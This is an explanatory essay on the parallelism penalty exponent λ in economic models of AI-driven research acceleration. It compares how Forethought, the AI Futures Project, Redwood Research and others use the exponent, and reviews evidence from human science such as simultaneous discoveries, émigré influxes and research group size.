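# Estimating the Parallelism Penalty in AI Research Models from Experiments with Teams of AI Agents

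## What the parallelism penalty is

The parallelism penalty is how far research progress falls short of a proportional speed-up when more researchers work at the same time. For example, a laboratory that doubles its staff might progress one and a half times as fast instead of twice as fast. Growth economists call this effect "stepping on toes" and measure it with an exponent, λ (lambda). There is no penalty when λ is 1, and the penalty grows as λ falls.

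The exponent λ matters to AI forecasts because AI researchers would be easy to copy. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, whereas a developer with a capable enough AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow. The speedup from going from one AI researcher to a thousand copies depends on λ, but also on several things easily confused with it: how much computing power the copies have for experiments, how fast and how good each copy is, and how hard the remaining problems are.

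### Two factories and two research teams

Economists have a standard reason for expecting twice the inputs to give twice the output. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), a survey of growth theory, illustrates it with computer chips. A company that builds an identical second factory, with identical workers and materials, makes twice as many chips. It does not need a second chip design, because a design is nonrival, meaning any number of factories can use it at once.

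Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that if two research teams described the same algorithm, the second description would be worth almost nothing. Ideas are nonrival, so many factories can use the same one at once, and a second team adds little by producing it again. Extra researchers speed up progress only as far as someone can split the research into different useful tasks, run them side by side and combine the results. Duplicated work limits the speedup, and so do steps that have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

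### The law of motion

Charles Jones published the equation behind most of the forecasts in 1995, as a description of productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion and note that researchers have since applied it to single technologies, among them computer hardware, farming and medicine. The research organisation Forethought adapted it to AI software. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the law reads as follows, leaving out constants that only set the units:

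dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), where R = L^α · C^(1−α)

S is the software level, meaning the efficiency and quality of AI algorithms apart from the hardware they run on, and dS/dt is the rate at which S rises. People usually count software progress in doublings, so the proportional rate is more useful. Dividing both sides by S gives this rate, the pace of progress, as a · R^λ · S^(−β). The constant a sets the starting pace.

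R is the research input, which combines L and C. L is the thinking work that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. C is experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, excluding the computing power that runs the AI researchers. The labour share α sets the weight of thinking relative to experiments. At α = 0.5, doubling both L and C doubles R, while doubling L alone multiplies R by only 1.41.

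The exponent λ then converts research input into pace. With λ = 0.6, the value Forethought uses, doubling all research inputs multiplies the pace by 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52. A tenfold increase multiplies it by about 4, and a thousandfold increase by about 63.

That last figure assumes a thousand times the experiment compute as well as a thousand times the researchers, but copying an AI model provides only the researchers. If experiment compute stays fixed and α is 0.5, a thousand copies multiply the pace of research by about 8. Even without a parallelism penalty, the fixed compute would limit the speed-up to about 32 times, and the penalty reduces it further to 8. Anyone who measures the speed-up from a larger team has to know which of these two constraints limited the result.

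The product λα, which is 0.3 in this example, is called the combined labour exponent, p. It is the number of doublings in the pace of software progress for each doubling of the number of parallel researchers, with experiment compute held fixed. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 1.23.

### Too many at once, or ideas getting harder

The other exponent in the law, β, also describes diminishing returns, so the two are easy to confuse. λ depends on how many researchers work at the same time, while β concerns how far the field has already come. Jones compares the second effect to fishing in a pond with 100 fish, where every catch leaves fewer behind and the next takes longer, however many people are fishing. Jones uses a single exponent φ where Forethought has 1−β, and φ combines this fishing-out effect with the opposing effect of old discoveries helping researchers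 make new ones.

"Harder" here refers to proportional improvements. Forethought's median assumption is β = 0.25, so if research input stays constant, each doubling of software lowers the pace of the next by about 16 per cent. After ten doublings, the pace is less than a fifth of what it was.

A field can use a hundred researcher-years by employing a hundred people for one year or ten people for ten years. Suppose each person has the same experiment compute per year of work. At λ = 0.6, the hundred people produce 100^0.6, or about 16, units of effective effort. The ten people produce about 4 units a year, or 40 over the decade, which is two and a half times as much. The parallelism penalty is this difference in effective effort from the same number of researcher-years. How much software each unit of effective effort produces depends on β, which is the same in both cases.

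Historical data rarely allow such a clean comparison, because research staff and accumulated knowledge usually grow together. Erdil and colleagues show that when a field's inputs and outputs both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates gives λ/β but not λ or β separately. A field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 and a field with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.75 both have a ratio of 1.2, so their records would look alike over a long period of steady growth. But if each field suddenly received ten times the research input, the first would speed up by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of nearly 8. Trammell therefore calls for experiments that separate the returns to parallel effort from the growing difficulty of the problem, for instance by giving AI teams of different sizes the same task and the same amount of time.

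### More, faster and better researchers

A more capable generation of AI can add to research in three ways: there can be more copies, each copy can think faster, or each can be a better researcher. The parallelism penalty applies directly only to adding more copies.

A researcher who thinks twice as fast does the same work in the same order in half the time, without duplicating any of it, and can still use each result to guide the next step. Forethought gives the example of an AI system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the thirtyfold increase in number multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the thirtyfold increase in speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. This calculation applies λ only to the increase in number, but it applies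 α to both increases because faster researchers still have to share a fixed supply of experiment compute.

On the same assumptions, doubling every researcher's speed has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by 3.2. Totals in "human equivalents" can therefore mislead. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that around the time AI can do all AI research, a developer could run about 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI scientist. Multiplying the copies by their speed gives a million human research scientists. But at λ = 0.6, a million researchers at ordinary speed would supply only about 4,000 units of effective labour, while 20,000 researchers at 50 times that speed would supply about 19,000. A forecast that applies λ to the full million understates the labour almost fivefold.

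Researcher quality is harder to include in the law. A better researcher chooses more promising experiments and learns more from each, and perhaps no number of weaker researchers could match that. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) therefore models "research taste", the skill of setting directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments, separately from the automation of coding. It predicts that improvements in taste, more than extra coding labour, will drive any runaway progress. If that is right, λ matters less than in models where most of the gain comes from having more researchers.

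Forethought instead converts quality into copies. It counts an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if the improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would. This keeps the equation simple, but the penalty still enters indirectly. When an additional copy contributes less, a given gain in quality is worth more copies, so the conversion rate depends on how well researchers work in parallel.

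### Where the exponent sits

Published models differ in what they apply λ to. In the law of motion above, λ applies to R, so it covers labour and experiment compute together. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does the same, with a more flexible formula for combining the two inputs, and calls λ a potential "parallelization penalty". A model can instead apply λ only to the number of parallel researchers, before combining their labour with compute. Forethought uses the first version in its main law and the second in the calculation with 30 copies at 30 times the speed.

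The table gives the factor by which the pace of software progress rises under each version, with λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5.

| Change | λ on labour and compute together | λ on the number of researchers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many researchers, same compute | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Researchers twice as fast, same compute | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Same researchers, twice the experiment compute | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Twice as many researchers and twice the compute | 1.52 | 1.74 |

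Where λ is placed makes no difference if only the number of researchers changes, because the exponent on their number is λα either way. It matters when speed or compute changes too. If λ covers the whole research input, the crowding penalty applies to running more experiments at once and to faster thinking, just as it does to employing more people. In Forethought's example, the total speed-up would then be about 8 instead of 15. Applying λ only to the number of researchers more closely fits the idea of people stepping on each other's toes. An argument for applying it to the whole input is that two experiments that answer the same question waste computing power, just as two researchers who have the same idea waste thought. A value of λ taken from one kind of model has to be converted before it can be used in the other.

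### Why copies of an AI make the exponent matter

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software, without more hardware. Better software lets a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the software further. In the law of motion, L therefore grows in proportion to S. Each doubling of software then raises the pace of progress through λα and lowers it through β, so progress accelerates only if λα is greater than β.

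In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining when it needs no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They stress that AI that can do all of AI research does not guarantee such an acceleration, since diminishing returns may still be too strong.

The exact value of λ has rarely been urgent for human research, because research effort grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts worldwide growth at less than 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 140 years. It estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. A small error in λ matters much more over a thousandfold increase than over one doubling. When research effort doubles, effective input grows by a factor of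 1.41 if λ = 0.5 and 1.62 if λ = 0.7. When effort increases a thousandfold, the factors are 32 and 126.

Such a calculation also assumes that the same exponent holds from the first researcher to the thousandth. The law of motion makes this assumption more for convenience than because of evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lets the exponents vary, treating each as an elasticity, or the percentage change in output for a one per cent change in an input, at a particular point. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary AI companies with much less and much more research labour than today's, and raises a related difficulty. If the penalty gets worse as staff numbers rise, what a company would lose by shrinking is a poor guide to what it would gain by growing. An exponent measured between two team sizes is therefore local, and applying it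 to much larger teams is an extrapolation.

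## How forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use the exponent

Forecasters who give λ a number put it between 0.5 and 0.7, but they apply it to different things. One forecast applies it to the AI researchers a company gains when AI takes over its research, another only to coding labour, and a third to the past growth of human staff. The same change in λ can therefore double the speed-up in one forecast and hardly change it in another. Other forecasters leave λ unset because their method does not need it.

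### The jump when AI takes over research

Forethought's forecast starts when an AI company hands all its research to AI systems, and assumes the company's computing power stays constant afterwards. It gives a probability of about 60 per cent that the company then fits more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it fits more than ten years into the same period. The forecast uses λ = 0.6 twice, to estimate the initial jump in the pace of progress and how that pace changes afterwards.

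Replacing each human researcher with 30 AI researchers who think 30 times as fast multiplies labour by 900. With α = 0.5, this speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^(0.5λ) × 30^0.5. If the same increase in labour came entirely from more copies working at human speed, the factor would be 900^(0.5λ).

| λ | 30 times as many researchers, each 30 times faster | 900 times as many researchers at human speed |
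|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 30 |

Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the speed-up in the first case and quadruples it in the second. So λ matters more to a company that can only run a large number of slow AI researchers than to one whose AI researchers think much faster than people.

Forethought's simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. Forethought chose this range after comparing the formula's estimate of 15 with several others. Five AI researchers surveyed gave overall guesses that imply a tenfold speed-up in software progress, but their guesses for each source of speed-up imply 28-fold. Another estimate, 21-fold, is based on how much researchers think they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made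 the easiest improvements already. A finding that λ is 0.4 instead of 0.6 would therefore change only one of the estimates behind the median, from 15 to 11, and both values are well inside the range.

### How the pace changes afterwards

After the jump, AI labour grows with software while ideas get harder to find, so the pace of progress is proportional to S^(λα−β). Forethought rewrites that exponent using p, which is λα, and the returns to software research r, which is λα/β. The returns r give the number of times software doubles when cumulative thinking work doubles. Since β equals p/r, each doubling of software doubles the pace this many times:

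p(1 − 1/r)

The pace of progress rises if r is above 1, which makes the expression positive, and falls if r is below 1, which makes it negative. The exponent p affects the size of the change but not its direction. Forethought's median for p is 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6, and its median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how many times the pace doubles for each doubling of software.

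| | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| p = 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| p = 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The value r = 2.5 is close to Forethought's median among the cases where progress accelerates. At that value, with p = 0.3, software has to double five or six times before the pace of progress doubles. At the overall median of r = 1.2, with the same p, it has to double twenty times.

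Uncertainty about λ alone cannot account for the full range of p. With α = 0.5, the upper end of 0.6 would require λ = 1.2, which means that doubling every research input would more than double the pace. A p of 0.6 is more plausible if thinking work also counts for more than half of research input, for instance with λ = 0.8 and α = 0.75.

Even this wide range has a limited effect on how long an explosion takes. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. If r stayed at 2.5, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take 2.9 months with p = 0.15, 2.3 months with p = 0.3 and 1.6 months with p = 0.6. Raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 cuts the time for these doublings by a factor of 16. Forethought accordingly labels p "less important" in its list of the model's four main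 parameters. But λ also affects the initial speed-up, which the simulation draws separately, so anyone who revises λ has to change both p and the initial speed-up by hand.

Forethought's simulation also lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software cannot improve any further. A run that starts at r = 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings. From then on, a larger p makes progress slow down faster, which seems odd because a larger p is supposed to mean a smaller parallelism penalty.

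Forethought draws p and r independently. If p doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while r stays at 1.2, β has to double as well, from 0.25 to 0.5, so ideas get harder to find more quickly. Forethought discusses this as a possible objection and defends the choice on the grounds that the best historical evidence concerns r, so a higher guess for λ should go with a higher guess for β. That is reasonable while λ is a guess about the same researchers who produced the historical record. It is less reasonable when λ is measured on AI copies, because the measurement provides no new information about β and would therefore change r.

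### A penalty on coding labour only

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets λ at about 0.5 and applies it only to coding. The model adds up the coding done by people and by AI systems and raises the total to the power 0.5. The result is "serial" labour, or how much faster the original coders would have to work to get as much done. With its median settings, the model estimates that AI's help at the start of 2026 is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many coders. After the penalty, that is equivalent to making the coders 1.34 times faster.

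Coders mostly build and run experiments, so the model combines their serial labour with experiment compute to give "experiment throughput", X:

X = [w · (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) · (N^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

N is coding labour, C is experiment compute and w is the weight on compute. The power of 0.65 on compute is a separate penalty for running more experiments at once. If ρ were zero, the formula would reduce to Forethought's product of labour and compute. Because ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, so each is worth less when the other is scarce. With compute fixed, even unlimited coding labour can raise throughput only up to a limit.

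The forecasters are very unsure where that limit lies. Their 90 per cent interval for the effect of unlimited coding labour runs from a doubling of the pace of research to a 201-fold increase, and λ matters much more if the limit is high. If coding labour rises a thousandfold and the limit is a doubling, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.3 with λ = 0.5 and 1.6 with no parallelism penalty. If the limit is 201-fold, the speed-ups are 5.5 and 19 respectively.

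The model then multiplies throughput by research taste. Having more AI researchers does not raise taste, because the model uses the researchers' average taste. Taste alone can therefore drive an explosion, whatever the value of λ, if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This condition holds in 38 per cent of the simulations. In the median case it does not hold, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. The AI Futures Project also objects to Forethought's practice of converting every gain into an equivalent number of parallel workers, which it considers a much less natural unit than research taste.

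In this model, measuring λ precisely would mainly help predict how much AI coders speed up research before AI can choose its own experiments.

### Reading the returns from past growth

A third use of λ is to work out how much research labour past progress took. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the number of people improving language models, adjusted for quality, doubles every year. With λ = 0.7, a value borrowed from an earlier forecasting model, doubling the staff is equivalent to having the original staff work 1.6 times faster.

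Greenblatt also estimates that hardware grows fourfold a year, and gives labour a weight of 0.6 and compute 0.4. Research input then grows about 2.3-fold a year. If software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, it doubles about 1.5 times for every doubling of research input. Only labour would grow in a software intelligence explosion, so the returns are 0.6 × 1.5, or about 0.9, just short of the 1 needed for acceleration. But Greenblatt thinks better software raises the supply of AI labour more than proportionally, perhaps by the square of the efficiency gain, because it also makes each AI researcher more capable. That would double the returns to 1.8.

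Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of historical ratio but do not set λ. They need only λ/β, which they call the "return to R&D" and calculate from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They can leave λ unset because their definition of research effort assumes that doubling every input doubles effort. Any penalty for working in parallel then shows up in how progress responds to that effort.

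To test whether acceleration would sustain itself, they combine this return with two other quantities: how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities, and how much a gain in capabilities raises research effort. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests. One point on the index is about the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Acceleration sustains itself if one more point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. They estimate the actual gain since early 2025 at 9 per cent, using a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think overstates the benefit. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

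*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) keeps λ in its equations but does not assign it a number, because the ratios that can be inferred from growth rates are enough to determine whether progress accelerates.

Tadepalli's main complaint about the standard law of motion is that it implies enough first-year computer science students could always do better AI research than the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A parallelism penalty raises the number of students required, but the implication remains because a power law never levels off. At λ = 0.6, for example, 46 ordinary researchers match one who works ten times as fast. Trammell likewise argues that models of technological development have left out how far people can divide and recombine research.

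Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do. More AI copies speed up the automated tasks, but the human tasks limit total output. The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, so an unlimited number of copies could raise research output at most sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do nine tenths. At λ = 0.6, a sixfold increase in research output would speed up progress by only 2.9 times. An observer who saw thousands of added AI researchers produce such a small speed-up could easily attribute it to crowding, even though much of the cause was a shortage of people for the remaining tasks.

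In this model, an explosion requires AI to take on new tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough on the tasks it already does. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulated draws. The result leaves out experiment compute, so it shows what AI labour could do if that compute never ran short.

Both models leave λ unset, so the historical ratio can indicate whether progress would accelerate but not how quickly, which depends on λ or β separately. The table of p and r shows that two forecasts with r = 2.5 can differ fourfold in how quickly the pace rises. The method also assumes that AI labour adds to research in the same way that human labour did. Cunningham and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, because it lets them use records of human research to predict the effect of AI research.

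### How scarce compute can hide the exponent

All these forecasts depend on an assumption about whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without more compute eventually achieves almost nothing. Forethought's formula fixes the elasticity at 1.

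In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and they measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. Each one per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in compute per employee, which gives a first estimate of 2.58 and makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

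Their second estimate assumes that experiments have to run at close to the size of the company's largest models, so the cost of an experiment grows as the models grow. On that measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if researchers could not do without large experiments. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

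The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed, from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The level of that ratio would not affect their result, but a change in it over time could. Even the level is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The first version's estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the complements side of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way.

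Whether λ affects the possibility of a lasting explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. In the notation used here, Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth requires λ > β if the two are substitutes, and λα > β if the elasticity is exactly 1. If they are complements, it requires β < 0, which means that proportional improvements become easier to find as software advances. Forethought's median values, λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, meet the first two conditions and fail the third. If labour and compute are complements and β is positive, no value of λ could produce an explosion, because the fixed supply of compute limits how much research effort any number of AI copies can provide.

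The same uncertainty affects any attempt to infer λ from the performance of a larger team. Suppose a laboratory expands its research staff tenfold but keeps the same experiment compute, and that labour and compute had equal weight before the expansion. The table applies λ to the two inputs together, as in the main law of motion. Its last column gives the λ an observer would infer if progress were twice as fast after the expansion.

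| Elasticity between labour and compute | Speed-up with no parallelism penalty | Speed-up with λ = 0.6 | λ inferred from a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | no value fits |

An observed doubling of pace is therefore consistent with a severe penalty, Forethought's penalty or a mild one, depending on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. A forecaster who took λ = 0.45 from the first row and used it in a model with an elasticity of 1 would predict a speed-up of only 1.7 for the same laboratory, whose pace had in fact doubled.

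Cunningham and colleagues call the existing estimates of the elasticity inconclusive. Ideally, they would estimate it with an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute. The cheapest alternative they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The last answer is the most useful for estimating λ, because doubling both inputs leaves compute per researcher unchanged. The elasticity then has no effect, and the pace should rise by a factor of 2^λ.

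## Estimates from human researchers

The values of λ in these forecasts come mostly from convention and judgement. Economists introduced the exponent to describe whole economies, and forecasters borrowed it for AI. Growth statistics can't separate λ from the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the best independent evidence comes from studies of crowding among scientists and programmers. Those studies measure duplication, publications or delays rather than λ itself.

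### From a growth model to 0.6

Jones introduced λ in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work. He restricted it to values above 0 and up to 1 but did not estimate it. Jones concluded that progress gets harder to sustain as knowledge accumulates. His main evidence was that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had grown about fivefold since 1950, while productivity growth had not risen. Those figures would put λ close to zero if ideas had stayed equally easy to find.

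In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, which amounts to the simplifying assumption that λ is 1. They found, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The assumption suited their question, which was how many more people it takes to keep growth steady, but it means that any duplication among researchers shows up in their results as ideas getting harder to find.

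Patent studies give lower numbers. Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that estimates of how patents respond to research spending ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling the spending would raise patents by 7 to 52 per cent. But patents are a poor count of ideas because companies change how readily they apply for them.

The value of 0.7 that Greenblatt borrowed comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 economic model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model simulates the automation of the whole economy, with separate equations for producing goods, hardware research and software research. Davidson called this exponent the "R&D parallelization penalty". *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* objects that the name suggests a penalty only for concurrent work, but the mathematics seems to cover more.

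Davidson and Tom Houlden later lowered the value to 0.6 in the forecast they wrote for Forethought. In a footnote to that number, they write that they are "not aware of good evidence about the value of this parameter" and refer readers to the discussion of the penalty in the 2023 model. One reader complained of seeing no justification for the estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour after going through the paper twice. The complaint is fair, though Davidson and Houlden do acknowledge the lack of good evidence.

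Davidson has also given 0.4 as his median, in an exchange with Greenblatt, and added that Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the survey of idea production, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. A value of 0.4 implies that a thousand average researchers achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which Greenblatt found hard to believe. It also implies that a thousand researchers match a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which he found reasonable. He settled on about 0.55 for the team sizes that matter, and then wondered whether Davidson's figure also included the effect of scarce compute. The AI Futures Project's value of about 0.5, which covers only coding labour, lies between the two guesses.

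### Why steady growth cannot settle the value

As Erdil and colleagues showed, a period of steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. The pace of progress can stay constant only if the effect of growing research input cancels the effect of rising difficulty:

λ × (growth rate of research input) = β × (growth rate of software)

If a field's research input doubles every year while its software doubles 1.2 times a year, the pace of software progress stays constant both with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 and with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25. In the first case, each year's extra research input multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, and the year's software progress divides it by 2^(0.5 × 1.2), which is also 2^0.6. In the second case, both factors are 2^0.3.

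A sudden change in research input would distinguish the two cases. Suppose a new funder quadruples the field's research input overnight, including equipment and computing power, and the input then keeps doubling every year from that higher level.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the change | 1.2 doublings a year | 1.2 doublings a year |
| Pace just after, relative to before | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
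| Software after one year, relative to the old trend | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| After five years | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Eventually | 5.3 times | 5.3 times |

The long-run gain is the same because it depends only on λ/β. Estimating λ therefore requires frequent measurements of progress in the first months and years after the change. It also requires a reason to think that the field's own prospects did not cause the change. If funders quadruple a budget because a breakthrough has just made progress easy, the faster pace will make λ look too high.

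### What the survey of idea production measured

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the survey by Erdil and colleagues, who estimated λ/β in several areas of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each accepted change improves its playing strength, and the researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research input by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.12.

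Daily records like these could in principle help separate λ from β, because the number of tests rises and falls. But each test uses both a programmer's idea and computing power, so an exponent based on tests would mix crowding among people with crowding among experiments. Developers may also run more tests when they find a promising line of work, which is the same problem as with the well-timed funder.

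For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the researchers had only one average rate of improvement per field. They started with a broad range of assumed parameter values and updated it by comparing each rate with the number of people publishing relevant papers. Their median ratios were above 1 in all four fields, but the statistical evidence was not clear for any of them. With one observation per field, any separate estimate of λ would mostly reflect the initial range. Counting authors also misses contributions from other fields. For example, residual connections are a standard part of language models but came from computer vision research.

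The ratio for the whole American economy is much lower. Epoch AI quotes about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, and about 0.25 from its own replication. The gap between 0.32 and the software figures could mean that researchers across the economy duplicate each other's work more than software researchers do, that ideas outside software run out faster, or both. The ratio alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

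Forethought started its estimate of r, the returns to software research, from the computer vision ratio of about 1.4. It doubled that figure because better training also makes AI systems more capable, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It then cut the result to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware would stay fixed, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software matures. The cut from 3 to 1.7 depends on changing the estimated doubling time for training efficiency in image recognition from nine months to 16. Every step adjusts the ratio without changing λ.

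Language models are closer to the systems in the forecasts, but the measurements are no more certain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. For a given growth in researchers, the ratio varies by a factor of almost three across that interval alone.

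### When many researchers arrive at once

A few historical events provide the sudden changes that growth data lack. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated, and a large group joined American universities after 1992. Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subfields, so some Americans suddenly had many new competitors and others had hardly any. George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared the two groups in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). The Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' published less afterwards and more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

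Taken at face value, that would mean a very low λ. However, university posts and journal space did not grow with the number of mathematicians. Some of the Americans stopped publishing because they lost the positions that let them do research, which reflects competition for jobs rather than for ideas.

Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found the opposite pattern in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), a study of chemists who fled Nazi Germany. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields, with most of the increase coming from new people entering those fields rather than from established inventors producing more. The study therefore shows that an influx of experts can attract more researchers, but because the number of researchers changed, it cannot isolate what each additional one contributed. The émigrés also brought knowledge that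 Americans lacked, whereas λ describes adding more researchers of the same kind.

### Simultaneous discovery

The most direct sign of researchers duplicating each other's work is two of them making the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton described 264 such cases in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Two people or teams had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, four in 17, and between five and nine in the rest.

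These counts give a rough estimate of λ. Suppose researchers find the available ideas independently and at random, so that the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of discoverers per idea is μ, there should be μ/3 times as many triple discoveries as double ones, and Merton's figures give μ ≈ 0.85. Adding one per cent more researchers then increases the number of different ideas found by μ/(e^μ − 1) per cent, or 0.63 per cent, which is a local exponent of 0.63. Comparing quadruple discoveries with triple ones gives μ ≈ 1.33 and a local exponent of 0.48.

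Both results are close to the forecasters' values, but they support those values only weakly. Merton studied discoveries already known to be multiple, many of them famous, so his list does not show how many discoveries had only one author. Some ideas are also much easier to see than others, and researchers avoid topics they know a rival is working on. The calculation covers only duplication and leaves out time that researchers lose to coordination or waiting for results.

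A second team's work may still be useful. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between laboratories using a public database where structural biologists deposit protein structures. The deposits show when two teams were working on the same protein and which finished first. The losing teams were 2.5 per cent less likely to publish and 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal, and they received 20 per cent fewer citations. Some of the remaining citations may reflect useful confirmation or extra detail. But citations measure credit, and two papers that report the same structure can both receive it, so the study does not measure how much the second paper added to knowledge.

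### Team size in science

Studies of laboratories suggest that crowding also occurs within a group. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker collected data on 398 heads of research groups in the British life sciences for *Research Groups: How Big Should They Be?* (2015). Groups twice the size published more, but less than twice as much, and their papers were only slightly better cited. The researchers concluded that funders would get more from supporting additional groups than from enlarging existing ones.

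That recommendation points to the study's main limitation as a guide to λ. Members of a large group share one leader's attention, and new members may be less experienced than old ones. If output per person falls as a group grows but not when a field adds new groups, the penalty depends on how the field organises its researchers as well as on how many it has.

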